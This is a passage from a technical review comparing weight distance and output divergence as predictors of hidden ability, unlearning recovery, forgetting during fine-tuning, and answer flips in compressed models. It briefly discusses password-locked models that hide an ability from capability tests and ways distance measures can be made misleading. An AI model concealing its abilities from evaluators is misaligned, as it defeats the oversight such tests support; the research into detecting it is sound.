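Dufour and colleagues say that their results do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. Their explanation also fits small noise better than large noise. For a small step, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the change in the weights. At σ = 0.001, this approximation predicted 90 per cent of the cases in which noise changed the model's top token. It predicted 47 per cent at 0.004 and 25 per cent at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, where the approximation is poor. Voting can't explain the density they found either, because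 density is measured on single models. The language experiments by Dufour and colleagues also stop at 7 billion weights, just below the size of the Llama model that had the largest gain.

### Random search on eighteen models

Gröger and colleagues ran a version of the search that scores models individually, without voting. For each of 18 language models, they drew 300 perturbed copies at several noise levels, kept the 20 that did best on one set of questions and tested those on another set. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points on the new questions.

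On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 87 per cent of the selected copies were experts, but in ten of the models at most 3 per cent were. A few isolated experts could be due to luck, because the second set had only 64 questions and a copy needed only seven more right answers than the original to count as an expert. Experts did not consistently become more common with model size, since only 12 per cent of the selected copies of Qwen3.6-27B were experts.

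The search did much worse on nine behaviours, such as answering in French, copying the input or looking words up in an arbitrary table. It found experts in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. It found none in any model for answering in French, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic. Yet the trained shift adapters described earlier, which add one constant vector per layer, brought out all three behaviours to some degree, so a low solution density is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

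Gröger and colleagues attribute the difference to how precise the change has to be. They measured tolerance for error by lengthening, shortening and rotating their trained shifts and recording how often at least half of the gain remained. Random search found an expert in 17 per cent of the most tolerant quarter of cases and in none of the least tolerant quarter. If they are right, solution density measures how much inaccuracy an ability tolerates rather than the distance to the nearest solution.

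### Whether forgotten examples return

In unlearning experiments, researchers know what the model had learned, so they can check a prediction about hidden knowledge against the outcome. Siddiqui and colleagues tried to make small image classifiers forget particular training images. This setup let them train a new network from scratch without those images, which gave them a clear standard of comparison.

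In the main experiment, the network had been trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and the researchers tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network can recognise a typical aeroplane in a picture it has never seen. A network that had never trained on the 500 images got slightly fewer than half of them right, and further training on the other images didn't change this.

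Several unlearning methods matched that figure at first, lowering accuracy on the forgotten images to about 50 per cent. After some further training on only the retained images, that accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent, so information about the forgotten images must have remained in the weights.

The L2 distance between the original and the unlearned network predicted well which methods would fail in this way. The methods with almost complete recovery had moved the weights only a little. Two methods that steadily shrink the weights while training on the retained images had moved them further, and recovery was less complete. Siddiqui and colleagues designed the two most resistant methods to increase the distance. One rewarded distance from the original weights, and the other added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retained images.

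Gan and Isola's noise left a model's abilities mostly intact, whereas the noise method of Siddiqui and colleagues, followed by retraining, removed far more. Siddiqui and colleagues used a σ of 0.02, which is four times as large per weight, but their network has only about 11 million weights, so the whole step is about 66 long, much shorter than Gan and Isola's 418. Total length therefore can't be used to compare changes to networks of such different sizes.

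Another possible explanation for the correlation is general damage to the network. The methods that best resisted recovery also had the lowest accuracy on new images, so the distance may partly reflect how much the network lost overall, including what it had learned about the forgotten images.

### The straight path between two models

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a second predictor, linear mode connectivity. Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. With L for the loss, the height of the barrier between them is

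> largest value over t of L(θ_t) − (1 − t) · L(θ₀) − t · L(θ₁), where θ_t = (1 − t) · θ₀ + t · θ₁

As t goes from 0 to 1, the weights move from the first network to the second. A barrier above zero means some blend of their weights performs worse than the two networks do on average. Wang's interpolation test applied the same idea to language models.

The network trained from scratch without the forgotten images had a barrier between it and the original, and so did the networks produced by the two methods based on shrinking the weights. Some of the methods with almost complete recovery had no barrier. In these cases, the barrier test and L2 distance gave similar results. They gave different results for a method that trained the network to have a barrier. This method created a larger barrier than the others did but moved the weights only a short way, and it resisted recovery less well than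 the methods that increased the distance. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that L2 distance was more reliable than the barrier test.

Rescaling can also create a barrier between two networks that behave identically. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the two-weight network both multiply a positive input by 1, but the setting halfway between them, (5.5, 0.55), multiplies it by about 3.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, applied the test to unlearned language models. Along the line from the original model to the unlearned one, a blended model could behave almost like the original for much of the way, and most of the forgetting then appeared over a short stretch. Models tended to lose the ability to repeat the forgotten text word for word before they lost knowledge of its contents. Moving the weights half the distance can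 therefore produce much less than half the forgetting, even when they move straight toward the unlearned model.

They also found that a lack of barriers is a poor guide to finer differences in behaviour. They joined two unlearned versions of a model by a smooth curve and measured the models along it. Forgetting and retained knowledge stayed nearly constant, but a measure of how much the model leaks about its training data ranged between −100 and +100, where values near zero are best.

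### Which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, repeated the comparison between distance and recovery on Llama-3.2 language models with 1 and 3 billion weights, using a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Four of the unlearning methods (gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU) adjust nearly all the weights slightly. Two others, an existing method called selective pruning and the researchers' own forget–retain pruning, set a selected group of weights to zero.

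The table shows how far each method moved the weights and the amount of recovery. A score from 0 to 1 measures how much of the forgotten material a model reproduces, and recovery is the average rise in that score across several kinds of further training.

| Method | Distance (1B) | Recovery (1B) | Distance (3B) | Recovery (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.12 | 1.51 | 0.11 |
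| RMU | 0.77 | 0.42 | 1.49 | 0.28 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.19 | 1.36 | 0.23 |
| Selective pruning | 121 | 0.08 | 192 | 0.20 |
| Forget–retain pruning | 81 | 0.06 | 162 | 0.06 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights by almost the same distance, but about three times as much of the unlearned knowledge came back after RMU as after NPO. In the larger model, selective pruning moved the weights 127 times as far as NPO did, yet nearly twice as much came back after pruning as after NPO.

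Chen and colleagues argue that recovery depends on which weights are changed. Each weight in a layer multiplies one of the layer's inputs, and training changes that weight only when its input is active. If an input is active only on the forgotten material, further training on other material won't change its weights, so earlier changes to them will last.

Their score, the forget–retain alignment gap, turns this into a number. For a weight w whose input has average strength f on the forgotten material and r on the retained material, they define two kinds of importance:

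> importance for forgotten material = |w| · f / r
>
> importance for retained material = |w| · r / f

They then compare the pattern of squared weight changes with each of the two importance patterns, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions and 0 when they don't overlap. The score is the similarity to the first importance pattern minus the similarity to the second.

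In an example with two weights of size 1, the first has an input of strength 4 on the forgotten material and 1 on the rest, and the second has the reverse. Changing only the first weight gives a score of about 0.94 and changing only the second gives −0.94, although the L2 distance is the same in both cases.

The unlearned models were ranked by each predictor, and each ranking was correlated with recovery. A perfect predictor of resistance would have a correlation of −1, and a useless one about 0.

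| Models | L2 distance | L2 distance, without their own method | Alignment gap | Alignment gap, without their own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion weights | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

The columns that exclude Chen and colleagues' own method matter because they designed that method around the same idea as the alignment gap, so including it could make the gap look like a better predictor than it is. Without that method, the alignment gap still correlates well, but the correlation for L2 distance shrinks to −0.10. With only 24 models left, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.4, so −0.10 is no evidence of a link. Even the correlation of −0.36 over all 30 models is borderline evidence.

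The comparison excludes models whose general performance had collapsed. In a separate test that included models wrecked with random noise, those models scored highest on L2 distance, while the model that scored highest on the alignment gap had forgotten the material and still worked.

One result gives more support to weight distance as a predictor of whether accuracy recovers. In a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model tested on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, RMU moved the weights by 26 and accuracy later rose by 7 percentage points, while selective pruning moved them by 464 and accuracy didn't rise. But selective pruning had lowered accuracy only from 58 to 52 per cent, so there was little to recover.

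The alignment gap also has drawbacks. It is much better at separating pruning from the methods that adjust everything slightly than at ranking those methods against each other. It also requires examples of both the forgotten and the retained material as reference data.

### Short distances and long ones

The unlearning results fit the bounded criterion better when we treat short and long distances differently. The critical value is the distance from the unlearned model to the nearest weights that pass the test. The original model has the knowledge, so its weights pass, and the distance back to them is an upper limit on the critical value. After NPO on the larger Llama model, that limit is 1.51. With any cap above 1.51, the criterion counts the model as still having the knowledge, even though further training brought back little of it.

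A long distance from the original weights doesn't show that the knowledge is hard to restore. After selective pruning, the original weights are 192 away, but other weights that restore the knowledge may be much closer. The measured recovery suggests that they are.

Among models from ordinary training, weight distance probably predicts knowledge removal when it reflects how many of the relevant weights training has overwritten. This was roughly true of the methods Siddiqui and colleagues compared, which also lost some accuracy. A developer can make distance a poor predictor by shuffling the hidden units or, as WARP does, rescaling them, because either change increases distance without removing any knowledge.

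## What output divergence predicts in experiments

The most direct comparison of weight and output measures comes from research on forgetting. A model fine-tuned on a new task often gets worse at things it could do before. Shenfeld and colleagues found that output divergence predicted the size of this decline far better than any measure of weight change they tried.

### Learning a new task and losing old ones

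Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

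Light training teaches a model little and makes it forget little, so the experiment compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach across dozens of models trained with different settings. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics.

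Finding out why required far more runs than were practical with language models, so the researchers built a small substitute called ParityMNIST. A network is given a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. They first trained the network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Counting snapshots taken during training, this gave about 500 networks for each training method.

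They fitted a curve to forgetting against each candidate predictor. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Every figure in this table comes from ParityMNIST:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
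| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in internal signals, L2 | 0.55 |
| Change in internal signals, L1 | 0.52 |

For the language models, the paper reports only the forward KL figure, 0.71, and attributes the lower value to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The table also omits ordinary L2 weight distance, the default in most discussions of small modifications, so the experiment did not test it directly.

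Some of the fit probably reflects how long each network had trained, because both divergence and forgetting tend to grow during a run. But weight change also grows during a run, and it predicted forgetting much less well. The Fisher measure did worse than KL measured on the new task, which is a little surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, where the forgetting happens. This may be partly because the Fisher formula approximates KL only for small steps.

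Shenfeld and colleagues also counted changed weights and found that the count depended on the number format. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, a weight near 0.02 can move only in steps of about 0.00012, and rounding erases any update smaller than half a step. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed the same but the updates were no longer sparse. The same training could therefore pass a cap on the number of changed weights in one format and fail it in the other.

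### Labels chosen to minimise the divergence

Some other feature of reinforcement learning could both protect old abilities and keep KL low, which would produce a correlation between the two. ParityMNIST allows a better test because a network can be completely accurate on it in many different ways.

Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives these probabilities to the even digits and 0.1 in total to the odd ones:

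| Answer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always answer 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closest fully correct answers | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The last row removes the odd digits and scales up the rest. Its reverse KL from the original is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats. Always answering 0 is equally accurate, but its reverse KL is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2 nats. (Forward KL would be infinite for both rows, because each gives zero probability to odd digits that the original sometimes chose. A trained network never quite reaches zero.)

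One group of supervised networks learned to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another learned from labels drawn from the closest fully correct distribution, which Shenfeld and colleagues call the oracle. The oracle group kept more of its ability to classify clothing than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised networks trained on the answers of a reinforcement-learned network showed about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

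So the training method mattered mainly through the answers it led the network to give. This is considerably stronger evidence than the R² figures, although it comes from one artificial task and a network with about half a million weights. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no explanation for how divergence on a new task damages old abilities.

### Mixed results in language models

Later studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they find a much less regular relation between forgetting and KL. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on following instructions, general knowledge and the Countdown puzzle. They compared supervised training on the model's own correct answers, supervised training on a larger model's answers, and reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives the forward KL on the new task, then the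 average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
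| Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

In every row, reinforcement learning has both the smallest KL and the smallest drop. Between the two kinds of supervised training, however, the model with the larger KL had the larger drop in only two of the six rows. KL predicts the drop even less well across tasks. One model reached a KL of 70.6 with no drop, while another lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0.

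The correlation over all 18 models is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation. The curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language models accounts for 71 per cent. Most of the correlation seems to come from the gap between reinforcement learning and everything else.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, studied models learning from two collections of documents, one of invented news stories that contradict what the model had learned and one of biomedical texts. They measured forgetting in mathematics and instruction following for one Llama and one Qwen model. On the news stories, all four correlations between per-token KL and forgetting were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, at −0.40, −0.54 and −0.55.

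Each correlation was computed from only six training runs, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six points, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.8 in either direction, so none of the eight correlations is distinguishable from zero. The biomedical results therefore neither confirm nor refute the relation.

In a larger set of runs, Davion and Rui (2026, *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*) trained 27 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate a copy of the same model that was given extra help, such as a worked solution. The rank correlation between reverse KL per token and the change in old abilities was −0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. For KL per answer, it was −0.48, so adapters with larger divergence tended to forget more. No adapter changed the average score on old tasks by more than 3 points, so there was little forgetting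 to predict.

Ranking the adapters by KL per token gave almost no indication of their ranking by KL per answer. One kind of training on logic puzzles gave 4.10 nats per token but only 20.6 per answer, because the answers were five tokens long. A mathematics adapter had 0.09 nats per token but 40.4 per answer, because its answers were about 550 tokens long. An evaluator could make either adapter look like the larger modification by choosing which average to report.

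There is also some support for the original finding. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned several models on school mathematics and found that their safety and helpfulness scores fell as per-token KL rose, with larger models losing less. In experiments with robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that preventing forgetting required a large pretrained model and LoRA adapters as well as reinforcement learning.

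### A setting where weight distance does well

Weight change scored low in ParityMNIST, but it can track forgetting closely in other kinds of network. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, on satellite images and pet breeds, and measured forgetting as lost accuracy on a standard set of everyday photographs. Over 48 runs, relative L2 weight change had a rank correlation of −0.84 with the share of accuracy the model kept. On two further datasets, the correlation was −0.88.

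Xia didn't measure KL. The closest measure was how much the image encoder's output vector changed for each image from the new task. Its correlations were −0.92 and −0.94, only slightly stronger than those for weight change. The main experiment's runs covered only 16 configurations, too few to establish which of the leading measures is best.

Weight distance may have done well partly because the runs differed mainly in learning rate, and a higher rate moves the weights further, changes the outputs more and causes more forgetting. When Xia changed which weights could move, greater weight distance no longer meant more forgetting. Training only the last block at a high learning rate moved the encoder's weights further than training the whole encoder at a lower rate, but the model kept 84 per cent of its old accuracy instead of 22 per cent.

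### Why the new task's inputs may be the wrong place to look

KL on the new task is easy to measure because whoever trains the model already has those inputs, but forgetting happens on other inputs. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that KL on the new task can stand in for KL on the old one only when the two tasks are similar enough. In their tests, models trained with reinforcement learning also forgot a good deal over a sequence of recent tasks that combine pictures and text, including navigation and financial charts.

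They prove a limit that applies to KL on the old task. If K is the total forward KL per answer there, and scores run from 0 to 1, then

> change in average score ≤ √(K / 2)

If K is 0.02 nats, accuracy on the old task can't fall by more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which allows any drop. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar but looser limit with reverse KL. These limits don't predict how much accuracy will fall, because a model can change its wording a great deal and still get the answers right.

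Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model as Shenfeld and colleagues, also on science questions, and measured KL on the old tasks. The model given supervised training and then reinforcement learning had a larger KL than the model given supervised training alone, yet it kept more of its old abilities. It also kept more of the attention heads that the original model relied on, about 68 per cent against 52. Preserving these heads may explain why it forgot less, but this explanation is tentative because the result comes from one model family and one new task.

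Neutral text isn't a safe substitute either. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared three ways of teaching a model several tasks in a row and measured how far its internal signals moved. On inputs from each old task, the movement had a rank correlation of 0.85 with forgetting. On generic inputs, a method that stores new material in a separate memory moved the signals least, but it caused as much forgetting as the method that moved them most. Predicting forgetting therefore involves a dilemma over reference data much like the one in capability tests.

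### Forgetting is a different question from hidden ability

All of these experiments test how much a model loses. A measure could predict that well without helping to determine whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, which is the purpose of a capability test.

In ParityMNIST, all the fine-tuned networks come from the same original network, so they all start with whatever hidden skill at parity it has. They can reach the same accuracy at very different KL, depending on which correct answers they learn to give. An evaluator therefore can't use the KL of a particular training run to determine how much of the skill was there at the start.

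Counting only the oracle's KL may suit the bounded criterion, which depends on the smallest change that works, but it can't separate a password-locked model from the weak model it imitates. A proof by Shenfeld and colleagues implies that the smallest reverse KL to a model that is always correct depends only on how often the original model already answers correctly. A cap on target-task divergence has the same limitation.

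KL also doesn't measure how much a model improved. Davion and Rui trained three adapters on logic puzzles using worked solutions from different sources. The adapters' per-token KL differed by at most a factor of 1.22, but their accuracy on the puzzles differed by 42 percentage points. On hard mathematics problems, most of Davion and Rui's adapters changed the model's outputs without detectably improving its accuracy.

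A model can learn new material without forgetting much, so a lack of forgetting after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the model already had the knowledge. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on invented news stories, which it couldn't have known beforehand. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on questions about the stories from 15 to 41 per cent, but lowered its score for following instructions from 81 to 66. Their own method, which trains the model to predict each sentence as it would if it could see the preceding text, reached 44 per cent on the same questions and lowered the score for following instructions only to 78.

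A fall in a benchmark score may also overstate what the model has lost. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly harmed skills, such as following instructions, that the developers had added after the original training on text, and tended to return the model to its earlier behaviour. In the relearning experiments, knowledge that seemed to be gone often came back after brief further training.

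A direct test would take pairs of models that behave alike, one with a hidden ability and one without, fine-tune both to the same score and compare the distances. Password-locked models would make this possible. None of the experiments on forgetting includes such a pair.

### Compressed models with the same accuracy and different answers

Compression provides evidence about the opposite case, in which a model's outputs change but its measured ability stays about the same. Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits or deleting some weights. They usually check that accuracy on benchmarks hasn't fallen.

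*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting "flips" in addition to measuring accuracy. Flips are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After compression, it gets 50 of those wrong and 50 others right. Its accuracy is still 70 per cent, but 10 per cent of its answers have flipped. The paper found that KL divergence correlates well with flips, and it classes both as measures of distance, not of capability, as accuracy is.

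More recent work supports the link between divergence and flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites Almeida Felicio's finding that the flip rate in 19 compressed language models was close to the average total variation between the original and compressed models' outputs. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nikolić and colleagues in which KL tracked how much two models disagreed but not which was right.

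On a single question, even the link between KL and flips can fail, because a flip also depends on how close the original probabilities were. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and compression swaps them, the answer changes at a KL of only 0.0008 nats. If the probabilities go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.70 and 0.30, the answer stays the same even though the KL is 0.20 nats, about 250 times as large.

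Output divergence doesn't show whether a model's answers got better or worse, which matters most for capability tests. If 100 of 1,000 answers flip, accuracy may have risen by 10 percentage points, fallen by 10 points or stayed the same.
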